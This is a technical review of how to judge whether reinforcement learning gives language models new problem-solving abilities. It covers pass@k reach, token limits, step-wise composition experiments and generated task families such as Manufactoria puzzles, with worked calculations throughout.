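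The limit can also work against the RL model. Some training allows long answers and teaches the model to write more, so a short limit cuts it off on problems where the base model would have finished its answer. QuestA, an RL model trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens, scored below its base model on physics at 16,000 tokens but not at 24,000. Yang recommends comparing the models at or above the limit used in training. The share of finished answers should appear beside the score, because without it a reader cannot tell whether a higher score comes from better reasoning or from shorter answers.

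### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing comes from reaching an answer before the token limit, reliability comes from being right more often once an answer is finished, and reach comes from problems that meet Yang's test for new knowledge.

Suppose a base model finishes half its answers and gets 60% of those right, scoring 30%. The RL model finishes 90% and gets 70% of those right, scoring 63%. Of the 33-point gain, 28 points come from finishing more answers (the rise in the finishing rate times the RL model's accuracy, 0.4 × 0.7) and 5 from greater reliability (the base model's finishing rate times the rise in accuracy, 0.5 × 0.1). The split depends somewhat on the order of calculation. Using the base model's accuracy in the first product and the RL model's finishing rate in the second would give 24 and 9 points.

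Yang calculates reach first and applies this division to the remaining problems. Let U be the problems on which the base model finished all eight attempts and failed them all, and let V be the problems on which the RL model did so. For a benchmark of n problems,

reach = (sum of the RL model's success rates on U − sum of the base model's success rates on V) / n.

The subtraction counts differences in both directions, as in step 2 of the procedure. If the base model misses some problems by chance in eight attempts, the RL model should too, and the two effects should roughly cancel.

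Yang's main physics test had 300 problems. For 16 of the 20 RL models, the base model already finished at least 93% of its answers within the token limit used in training. On average, those 16 RL models gained 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. The other four, whose base models often ran out of tokens, gained 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. Reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models.

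### What happened to 121 apparently new problems

The lists of problems solved by only one model show a similar pattern. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Yang compared 18 of the RL models with their base models on the 300 physics problems, making 5,400 comparisons. Only the RL model solved the problem in 392 of these, and only the base model did in 457. In most of these cases, the losing model had left at least one answer unfinished. After Yang excluded those cases, 128 wins remained for the RL models and 153 for the base models. Reporting only the 128 would have been very misleading.

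Yang then followed up 121 of the RL models' wins over four base models. Each base model made 56 more attempts at the problems it had failed. Where it still failed, Yang generated new answers from both the base model and the RL model and read them.

| Result of the follow-up | Problems |
|---|---|
| The base model solved it within 56 more attempts | 87 |
| It was no longer a win for the RL model alone when both models answered again | 22 |
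| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The base model's physics was wrong in every answer | 3 |
| Total | 121 |

The nine differences in form are failures of the answer checker. In other cases of this kind, it accepted 0.225 mg but rejected the same mass written as 0.000225 g. Such errors can change the verdict on a whole model. The largest RL model, with 32 billion parameters, had a reach of 1.3 points under the original checker and 0.4 under a more lenient one.

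Of the 87 problems that the base models eventually solved, the RL model had solved 12 in at least half of its eight attempts. Frequent success by the RL model therefore does not show that the base model cannot solve a problem.

### How far the result extends

The 300 physics problems favoured finding little reach, because Yang had kept only problems that another 8-billion-parameter model solved at least sometimes, which removed many of the hardest ones. A second set of 671 physics problems had no such filter. Across 19 pairs of models, the RL models had 448 wins on this set and the base models had 289. With 24 more attempts, the base models solved 244 of the problems they had lost, and the RL models solved 187 of theirs.

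When only one model in a pair had solved a problem, Yang sampled that model again. In 162 cases the RL model solved the problem again and the base model had not solved it, compared with 70 cases of the reverse. On 276 recent competition mathematics problems, the counts were 44 and 17. These cases are not independent, because the same problems and base models recur across the pairs, but the RL models' lead on both harder sets is hard to dismiss as chance. The lead is small, at about five problems per pair out of 671 and between one and two out of 276. The base model also made only 32 attempts at each of these problems, so its true success rate on the ones it failed could be as high as 9%.

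Two RL models, QuestA and KnowRL, went furthest beyond the base model on the harder physics set. Their developers had included hints, such as partial solutions, in the training prompts. In 19 cases across the two models, the RL model was right in at least four of eight attempts and the base model was wrong in all eight. Yang had a language model check the answers against the reference solutions, and it confirmed 13 of the 19. The hints may have helped, but both models trained on the same hard problems, so the choice of problems could explain the result instead.

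The definition of reach also leaves out some possible new capabilities. If the base model gets seven attempts wrong and runs out of tokens on the eighth, the problem cannot count toward reach. Problems that the base model never solved but did not always finish account for about a tenth of the gain in the group where base models usually finished, and about a third in the group where they often ran out of tokens. Counting these problems would raise reach from almost zero to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, an RL model trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Some of them needed only more tokens. With 64,000, the base models solved 37 of 84 in the group that often ran out and 6 of 72 in the other. The rest are unresolved, although a separate comparison of solution steps suggests that the base models had most of what they needed.

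Yang's base models all reasoned at length already, many because they were distilled from a stronger model, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. The result does not show what happens when training starts from a model without that preparation, as it did in most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

A gain on particular problems may also not extend to others. In a small experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems from the same training set or on a separate test set.

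## Judging skill by skill

A list of newly solved problems does not explain what changed in the model. The RL model may carry out each step of a solution more reliably than before, or it may have learned to combine steps that the base model could already carry out separately. Testing the steps one at a time helps to tell these apart:

1. Write out the steps of a correct solution. Qu suggests taking them from human annotators, a stronger model or a program. Taking them from the RL model would build its habits into the test.
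2. Turn each step into a separate question, which supplies the correct result of the earlier steps and names the operation to perform.
3. Sample both models on every step and on the whole problem.
4. For each model, multiply the success rates of the steps and compare the product with the success rate on the whole problem.

Suppose a problem takes three steps. The base model gets each step right 50% of the time and solves the whole problem 12% of the time, close to the 12.5% you get by multiplying the three step rates. The RL model gets each step right 90% of the time and solves the whole problem 72% of the time, again close to the product, 73%. More reliable steps are then enough to explain the gain on the whole problem.

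Suppose the base model got each step right 90% of the time but solved the whole problem only 5% of the time, and training raised the whole-problem rate to 70% without changing accuracy on the steps. Then training improved something the step questions don't test, such as choosing the next operation or carrying a result forward.

### Training on single operations

Wang and colleagues applied this method to four invented systems of algebra, chosen so that the models could not have memorized the answers. Each system has an operation that combines two elements. In one, the elements are moves along a line, with distances written in base 7 using the letters a to g for the digits 0 to 6. "Forward ad" means forward 3 and "back ef" means back 33, so combining them gives "back ec", or back 30. The other three systems involve adding rotor settings on a simplified cipher machine, cancelling knitting instructions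 that undo each other, and shortening sequences of Rubik's Cube turns.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with GRPO for 100 steps on a set of 12,800 single-operation problems. They tested the models on 800 problems that needed two to five operations. They then compared success on whole test problems with success on each operation separately, where the models were given the correct intermediate result.

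The product of the step success rates correlated with success on the whole problem, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Success also fell with the number of operations roughly as the product rule predicts. Some of the Llama and Gemma base models scored close to zero on both measures, and training raised both. The problems that went from no successes in 128 samples to above the 12.5% threshold ended with an average success rate of about 60%.

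A correlation of 0.96 leaves about 8% of the variation in whole-problem success unexplained, but one of 0.69 leaves about half. Correlation also does not test whether the product predicts the right level, since it would be perfect even if success on whole problems were always exactly half the product. A judge should therefore also compare the two rates directly.

The RL models could carry out a chain of operations, even though their training never required one. They probably already knew how to work through a long expression, since ordinary arithmetic requires this too. This matters for the experiments below, in which models could perform the individual steps but could not chain them.

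The models improved at most operations, especially those that had started out weak, but the Llama and Gemma models became noticeably less reliable at some operations they had previously mastered. The Qwen models lost much less. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to training for the highest average success. Chance may account for part of the decline, because an operation that scored high partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time. But that would affect all the models, so it does not easily explain why Qwen lost so little.

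When a model gets worse at one step, it becomes less likely to solve any problem that uses that step, unless it improves at the other steps. If its accuracy on an operation falls from 95% to 70%, for example, it becomes about a quarter less likely to solve a problem that needs the operation once. Anyone judging the model should therefore report the change for each skill as well as the average.

### How better steps produce newly solved problems

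Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem that takes five independent steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, this becomes 0.7^5, or about 16.8%. Each step's success rate has slightly more than doubled, while the whole problem's has risen about 69-fold. Because the whole problem's success rate has gone from below their 2.3% threshold to above their 12.5% threshold, they would say that the model has gained the capability to solve it.

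They say that such a base model would have no successes in 128 samples. That is the more likely result, but the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)^128, or about 27%. With 1,024 samples it is about 92%. A judge who draws 128 samples will therefore usually call the problem unsolvable for the base model, even though 1,024 samples would usually include a success.

The number of steps matters as much as the budget. The table shows the effect of the same improvement, from 30% to 70% per step, on shorter problems.

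| Steps | Success on whole problem at 30% per step | Chance of a success in 128 samples at 30% per step | Success on whole problem at 70% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | over 99.9% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 97% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 65% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 27% | 17% |

The training is the same in every row, but under Wang and colleagues' thresholds, the four-step and five-step problems go from out of reach to solvable, while the two-step and three-step problems do not. The base model's success rate on the two-step and three-step problems is already above 2.3%, so they did not start out of reach.

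Even a modest improvement at each step can raise success on the whole problem several times over. On a five-step problem, raising the success rate at each step from about 47% to about 66% raises the overall success rate from about 2.3% to about 12.5%.

The model has therefore learned nothing new if we judge it by skill, since it could already perform each step 30% of the time. If we judge it by problem, the same result counts as a new capability at a budget of 128 samples, though probably not at 1,024.

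### When the product is wrong

The probability that every step in a solution is correct equals the probability that the first is correct, times the probability that the second is correct given that the first was, and so on. Multiplying the success rates from testing each step separately gives the same number only if each step succeeds as often after correct earlier steps as it does alone.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps doesn't predict how often a model solves the whole problem when the steps share a cause of error. Suppose all five steps use the same rule, and the model recalls the rule correctly in 30% of its answers. It gets every step right in those answers and every step wrong in the rest. Each step tested alone has a success rate of 30%, so the product is 0.24%, but the model solves the problem 30% of the time.

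The product is too high if steps become harder within a long solution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes tests in which a model performs a long series of turns. Accuracy fell at later turns even when the researchers replaced all the earlier results with correct ones. It fell further when the earlier results contained mistakes, so a model that makes one mistake becomes more likely to make another. Further mistakes matter only if the model could otherwise have noticed the first and recovered. In Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely.

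The product is too low if a model often corrects its mistakes, or if two mistakes cancel out, as in the solution printed by Yue and colleagues. It can also be too low if the model solves the problem by a route that avoids some of the listed steps.

A further difficulty is that the steps in a real solution may receive different inputs from those in the separate tests. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, give a limit on how much this can matter:

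chance of failing the whole problem ≤ C × error rate on single steps.

C compares how often situations arise in correct solutions with how often they occur in the single-step tests, where a situation is an operation together with its input. Each situation that can arise in a correct solution has a ratio, which is the sum of its chances of arising at each step divided by its frequency in the tests. C is the largest of these ratios. If the tests match the solutions exactly, C is the number of steps, so a model with a 1% error rate per step fails a ten-step problem at most 10% of the time. If one situation is ten times as common in the ten-step solutions as in the tests, C is at least 100. The limit on the failure rate is then at least 100%, so it doesn't rule out the model failing every time, even though it answers 99% of the single-step questions correctly.

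The limit does not apply if the tests leave out some situations. In a branching solution, for example, the model may have to choose among several possible operations. A test that presents one operation at a time does not measure that choice. As He and colleagues point out, even a perfect score on every step therefore does not show whether the model can solve the whole problem.

### Training on steps compared with training on whole problems

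He and colleagues also tested this experimentally with tasks on data structures such as arrays, heaps and search trees. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3]. In a longer task, it might have to make several insertions and deletions, each applied to the result of the last. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on either single-step or longer tasks, for the same number of training steps. They trained on tasks of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths of up to 30.

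Training on single steps often improved performance on those steps but carried over poorly to longer tasks. Gains were slight on tasks that repeated one operation, and there was little or no gain on tasks that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on longer tasks improved performance on those tasks and kept or raised performance on single steps. Two other models, from the OLMo and Llama families, behaved similarly on the mixed tasks.

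The difference was largest for segment trees, whose construction requires the model to combine results from separate branches. All the models did almost perfectly on the single steps. But on the full task, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the size grew, while the one trained on full tasks did much better.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models learned only single operations and then solved longer problems. The tasks may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' problems chained at most five operations of the same kind, and their models had considerable room to improve on many of those operations. In the segment-tree task, the single steps were already nearly perfect, so making them more reliable could hardly help.

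Evidence about whole problems and evidence about steps support different conclusions. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the answer, a model that solves 90% of the whole problems must get the first step right on at least 90% of them. But a model that gets 90% of the steps right in separate tests may still solve fewer than 90% of the whole problems.

### Teaching the functions before their combination

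Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment in which a model first learned individual steps and later learned to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model could not guess from the name what the function did.

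In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the definition of one function at a time and worked out the function's output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct answers, removed the definitions from the prompts, and trained the model on the results, so it had to recall what each function did from its name. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning on problems that showed only the names. One group of models trained on single functions, another on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a third on both. The test problems combined functions that the model had learned in the first stage but that had not appeared in the second.

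The model trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems. If combining functions were no harder than applying them separately, it would have solved about 81% of the problems with two functions and 73% of those with three. It solved fewer than 25% of the problems with two and almost none of those with three.

Practice on pairs gave much better results. The model trained with reinforcement learning only on pairs solved 64% of new two-function problems. Accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. Yuan and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same pairs, over several rounds. This reached only 15% on two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems, so practising combinations was not enough without reinforcement learning.

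*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure to combine skills in mathematics. Models trained with RL on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that RL did not teach the combination because training never rewarded it.

The researchers also used another language model to sort wrong answers to the three-function problems. Before the second stage, more than half of the responses ignored the combination, for example by applying only one function, and over 35% misunderstood how the functions fitted together. After RL on pairs, no answers ignored the combination, and 28.1% were correct. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function. The sorting method recorded such mistakes only when the tested model had understood the combination, so the results cannot show whether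 it became worse at applying single functions.

On five-function problems, the model trained on both single functions and pairs increased its lead over the starting model as the number of attempts grew. It led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points, or about 64 of the 256 test problems, with 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues argue that new skills do not show up on those benchmarks because the base model can already solve most of the problems.

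Learning to combine string functions also helped with Countdown, a task in which the model has to make a target number from given numbers, using each once. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both tasks, then used RL on string combinations but not on Countdown. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%, and a model that had practised string combinations without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, likewise find that models trained on Countdown reuse familiar subtasks in solutions with unfamiliar structures.

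RL may have partly restored an ability that Llama had before the experiment began. The first stage trained the model on about 116,000 answers to single-function problems, which may have taught it to expect only one function. Testing the original Llama on combined functions, with their definitions in the prompt, would help settle this. The product is also an imperfect guide because one string function can give the next a much longer input than any in the single-function tests. The first stage used strings of 3 to 10 letters, but this function puts brackets around every letter, which makes a string five times as long.

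### Separating the plan from its execution

Ordinary mathematics problems have no fixed list of functions to test. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) instead divide problem solving into planning (choosing the steps), executing (carrying them out correctly) and verifying (finding and correcting mistakes). They measured planning and executing.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH dataset and tested them on MATH-500, sampling 64 answers per problem. GPT-4.1-mini first summarized the steps of the reference solution without doing the calculations, then checked whether each answer contained all the essential steps. The plan grade is the share of answers that did, and the execution grade is the share of those answers that carried out the steps correctly.

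These two grades can be multiplied without assuming independence, because the second covers only answers with a correct plan. If 80% of answers have a correct plan and half of those carry it out correctly, 40% of all answers do both. The weakness is in the first grade, since an answer that uses a valid but different method may appear to have a bad plan. Qin and colleagues argue that this is rare on MATH-500, where most problems have one main approach of three or four steps. The problem would be more serious on olympiad questions.

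Even the smallest model planned correctly on most problems. Execution improved much more with model size, and RL also improved execution more than planning. The RL models made fewer mistakes in elementary mathematics and basic logic, but not in high-school mathematics. Some of the original mistakes depended on irrelevant details. On one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block".

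RL helped most on problems that the model could already solve some of the time. In a sample of the training problems, those that started with a 40% success rate gained about 45 percentage points. The largest gain on the test problems was about 35 points, for problems that started at around 60%. RL made two previously unsolved training problems solvable, but none of the previously unsolved test problems. Qin and colleagues call this limit a "coverage wall" and attribute it to weak planning.

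The average grades support that explanation only indirectly, because a model could plan well on most problems and still fail the hardest ones through bad plans, bad execution or both. Checking the plan grade on the unsolved problems alone would test the explanation directly. If that grade were high, training the model to execute plans better might be enough to solve them.

Qin and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a small model has to work out a sequence of actions and then apply it. At first, RL only slightly increased the number of problems the model could solve. The increase was larger when they removed misleading clues from the data, reduced the number of possible actions or used four times as much RL data. The limit on what RL can add therefore depends partly on the task and the training data.

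### Measuring steps and whole solutions separately

Before RL begins, Qu measures success on individual steps separately from success on whole solutions. For whole solutions, he uses pass@k at the largest k that compute allows and checks some of the correct answers for valid reasoning. For steps, he uses the success rate of the weakest one. Five steps at 90% each score 90%, although multiplying their success rates gives 59%. The weakest-step score is meant to detect a missing skill, not to predict success on the whole problem.

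The two measurements give four combinations.

| | Steps reliable | At least one step unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole solutions appear in samples** | Amplification: RL can make the solutions more common | The list of steps or the step questions may be wrong |
| **Whole solutions are rare or absent** | Composition-limited: the model does not combine the steps | Acquisition-limited: the model may lack a step |

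Qu's test, which gives the model the first few steps of a solution, helps locate the obstacle in a composition-limited problem. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time unaided and 60% of the time after seeing one correct step, the main obstacle is probably choosing how to begin.

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. He prepared several versions of three small models by giving them different worked examples, then trained each version in the same way with GRPO. The table gives the single-attempt success rate before and after RL, and the rates after RL are averages over three training runs.

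| Examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

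The models that had learned F and G separately performed both almost perfectly. The product rule would predict success on nearly every problem, but none produced a correct solution in 9,600 attempts (64 on each of 150 problems). RL did not help the two Qwen models, even though they had mastered every step, because they never sampled a complete solution and so never earned a reward.

Gemma improved because it could already solve a few of the training problems. After training, its success rate was 47.6% on one attempt and 50.0% within 64 attempts, so each trained model solved most problems either almost every time or almost never.

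The models trained on F and then on 300 combinations failed in the opposite direction. They got G right at most 1% of the time when asked for it alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and RL improved them considerably. Anyone relying on the separate test would have concluded that they lacked G. They had apparently learned it only as part of a longer problem, so failing a question about a single step does not prove that a skill is absent.

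In these experiments, the presence of complete solutions predicted the effect of RL better than the step scores did. Qu accepts that he has not yet shown step scores to improve the prediction. Step scores may still matter at an earlier stage, since the same 100 examples of combinations produced some complete solutions in every model that had already learned G and none in those that had not. But all three models are very small and both operations are trivial, so the result may not carry over to ordinary mathematics.

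The need for complete solutions may also explain why Yuan and colleagues' results differ from those of *Select and Improve*, which describes the two as in tension. In its experiment, models learned to solve separate problems in a finite number system and then trained with RL on chains of three to five problems. RL helped if the models had first seen examples of two-problem chains, but not if they had seen only the separate problems. Yuan and colleagues used RL on pairs, which a model is more likely to get right by chance. They also discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts failed, so their model must have produced some correct combinations for training to have any effect.

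### Is a new arrangement of known steps a new skill?

Suppose a model can apply f and g separately but cannot work out g(f(x)) until after RL. Yuan and colleagues count the combination as a new skill, citing Anderson's 1982 account of how people acquire skills by combining older ones. It meets the usual definition of a skill, since a tester can ask for g(f(x)) alone and it can serve as a step in a longer solution. But the model already knew every operation in the solution, and Wang and colleagues' results show that better steps alone can sometimes account for success on the whole. Counting every arrangement would also make the unit almost useless, because 25 functions form 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 ordered triples if repeats are allowed, so nearly every new problem would add a new skill. It is more informative to reserve the term for a general ability to combine steps, which a judge can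 test on combinations absent from training. Yuan and colleagues' model passes that test, since it improved on unpractised functions, longer chains and Countdown. If a model succeeds only on the combinations it practised, the judge should report newly solved problems and leave the list of skills unchanged.

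## Judging by task family

A task family gives the judge as many fresh problems as needed, all made by one rule. Success on dozens of unseen members is hard to put down to luck or to memorized answers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write a rule that generates problems, usually a template with parts that a program can vary, and generate separate training and test sets.
2. Sample the base model many times on the test problems to confirm that it fails on the family.
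3. Run RL on the training problems only.
4. Test the RL model on the unseen test problems, with the same sampling budget.
5. Test it on changed versions of the family to see how far the learning extends.

Failure on a whole family of problems is stronger evidence than failure on one problem, because the failures can be pooled. A run of 128 failures on one problem is consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, but 128 failures on each of 100 problems lower the limit on the average success rate to about 3/12,800, or 0.023%. The success rate on a few of the problems could still be higher than that.

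### A family of factory puzzles

Sun and colleagues followed this procedure with DELTA, a collection of generated programming families. The main ones come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A factory has only two kinds of part. A puller removes the symbol at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to its colour, and a painter adds a symbol to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text notation for the factories, so no model's training data could have included solutions written in it. Every prompt explains the notation in full.

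In HAS, one of the 14 families, the model must build a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given run of colours, such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red). The family had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. An answer fully passes only if the factory gives the right result in every test case. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did not fully pass any of the 100 test puzzles within 128 attempts. After training, it solved nearly all of them.

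Ordinary GRPO did not achieve this, because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages.

In the first stage, the reward was the fraction of test cases that a program passed. With this partial credit, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with hardly any programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues report a full-pass rate below 0.01% in one passage and below 1% in another.

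In the second stage, only a full pass earned a reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. Then it rose sharply, and further training brought it close to 100%.

During the long flat stretch, each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, so 450 steps took about 346,000 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, about 35 of those attempts would have passed fully, and at 0.5%, about 1,700 would have. The model could therefore have been finding correct programs all along, but too rarely for the curve to show it.

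Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking". The word originally described networks that memorize a small training set and only much later do well on new examples. In DELTA, the score on the training puzzles stays low and then jumps, so the two curves look alike but may have different causes. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and when they trained the Qwen model on two other sets of tasks. On one set, a Manufactoria family called REGEX, performance collapsed as training continued, so anyone who tested only the last checkpoint would have missed the gain.

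### Why learning can come all at once

A full pass makes further full passes more likely, which gives the model more to learn from. This kind of growth looks flat for a long time on an ordinary graph.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the effect in a setting where they could control everything the model had learned before RL. They trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on nine million text games. Each game has an obstacle, such as a locked chest, that a familiar tool, such as a key, usually removes. In some games the key never works, and the player has to switch to another tool after a few failures. The researchers made this switch rare in the training games, then ran RL and tested nine pairs of obstacle and tool.

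In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine pairs. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for only some of them in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Counting by obstacle would give nine new abilities in such a run, although the model had learned one general response. This is good evidence that a family can be the natural unit, at least when all its members require the same response.

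Whether a run succeeded depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one success with the new tool. If the base model's success rate on problem *i* is pᵢ and each group has N attempts, the expected number of such groups over a run is

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N],

where the sum covers every group in the run. About half of the runs learned to switch when this number was 35, one in ten when it was 10, and nine in ten when it was 80.

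At a success rate of 0.1%, a run with 48 groups of 16 attempts per step would take about 46 steps to produce 35 groups with at least one success. At 0.001%, it would take about 4,600 steps. The figure of 35 depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the model's size, so it does not carry over to HAS, but the calculation shows why a short run can make a family seem impossible to learn. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, for example, found that none of 90 runs learned the switch when it appeared in at most one in 232 relevant decisions. With four or eight times as much training at the one-in-232 rate, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

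The same arithmetic is a reason to study hard families separately. If a family makes up 1% of a mixed training set, the model produces successful groups from it a hundred times less often than if it trained on that family alone. An average can also hide gains on hard problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that these gains come after long training, while the model gradually forgets easy problems.

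### Families that stayed out of reach

Partial credit did not work for every family. PREPEND requires a factory that puts a given sequence, such as BR, at the front of the tape, which is awkward because painters add symbols only at the end. One solution is to paint a marker in a spare colour at the end, paint BR after it, and then move the original symbols one at a time from the front to the back. When the marker reaches the front, the factory removes it, leaving BR followed by the original tape.

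On PREPEND, the partial-credit score rose a little and stalled, and the model never produced a full pass. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method depends on the model's capacity and the family's difficulty. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports a similar limit on questions about cause and probability, where RLVR was ineffective if the base model reasoned too poorly. Neither result shows whether the model was unable to learn the family or needed more training or different preparation.

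Earlier training made a large difference on HAS. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic Manufactoria families and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, instead of giving partial credit. In REGEX, the factory must check whether a tape matches a pattern, such as one or more repeats of BRB. In COMPR, it must read the tape as a binary number and accept it if the number is large enough. The model trained on REGEX then mastered HAS almost completely, while the one trained on COMPR stayed at a low pass rate.

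Sun and colleagues explain this by noting that REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison seems to rest on one training run for each route, since their published settings list a single random seed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that two runs with the same settings can end with one learning everything and the other nothing. Several runs of each route would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

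In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied preparation with a task family whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The hard version has ten branches, each ten nodes long. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path for it during training, and all four RL methods tested failed, although three of them do more than reward correct final answers.

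Two of those methods credit each step according to how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer, so if no attempt succeeds, every step is worth zero. Sun and colleagues' partial credit avoids this problem because a program can pass some test cases without passing them all. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried measuring the value of steps with stronger models that could solve the graphs. This produced a signal, but the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

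Adding easier graphs solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones. Graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model often explored two branches and stopped. Graphs with branches of only two nodes didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a connection and never learned to backtrack. A mixture of all four types worked, so the trainer doesn't need to guess the right difficulty.

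*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains theoretically why intermediate problems matter. If a training set has large gaps between difficulty levels, learning stalls at each gap. With smaller gaps, progress at one level produces enough successes at the next for training to continue. The failure of COMPR suggests that an intermediate task family also has to exercise the right operations, whatever its difficulty.

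In a side result of the graph study, a model that trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard graphs, which have ten branches of ten nodes. Whether RL opened a new family here depends on how the family is described. If the family is "graphs with ten branches of ten nodes", it was new. If the family is "star graphs", it was not new under the any-member rule, because the base model already solved about 20% of those with three branches of three nodes.

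### Changing the family after training

High scores on unseen tasks from the same family show that a model has learned more than the training answers. But these tasks cover the same range of difficulty as the training tasks, and the same trick may solve all of them. Testing the model on changed versions of the family shows how general its learning is.

*OMEGA*, which contains 40 generators of mathematics problems, distinguishes three kinds of generalization, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. *Exploratory* generalization means solving harder problems from the same family. *Compositional* generalization means solving problems that require combining two separately learned skills. *Transformative* generalization means solving problems that look familiar but on which the familiar method fails.

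For example, the training problems on polynomial roots include the equation −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0, which a model can solve by listing the possible fractions and testing them. The transformative test uses x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no rational solution, so testing fractions cannot solve it. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵.

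Sun and colleagues applied the same three changes to programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model has to write Python code that predicts where the balls will be at given times. Training used 6,000 scenes, 1,000 for each of six features: a rotating ball, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers and several balls. The base model could already solve some of the easiest scenes, so training didn't need partial credit. Success on the training scenes jumped to about 70% near step 200.

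| Test scenes | Full passes after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Unseen combinations of features | 60–70% |
| Special scenes with perfectly repeating motion | near 0% |

The harder tiers use faster balls, tighter containers and shapes with more sides. Before RL, the model scored close to zero on the combinations. Its success after RL is striking because models in *OMEGA* mostly failed to combine skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two pieces of simulation code, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea about how its parts fit together.

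The near-zero result on repeating motion is harder to interpret. The balls obey the same physics in those scenes, so a fully correct simulator would handle them without a new strategy. The failure shows that the learned programs were not fully general. It does not clearly support Sun and colleagues' reading that the model needed a different strategy and could not find one.

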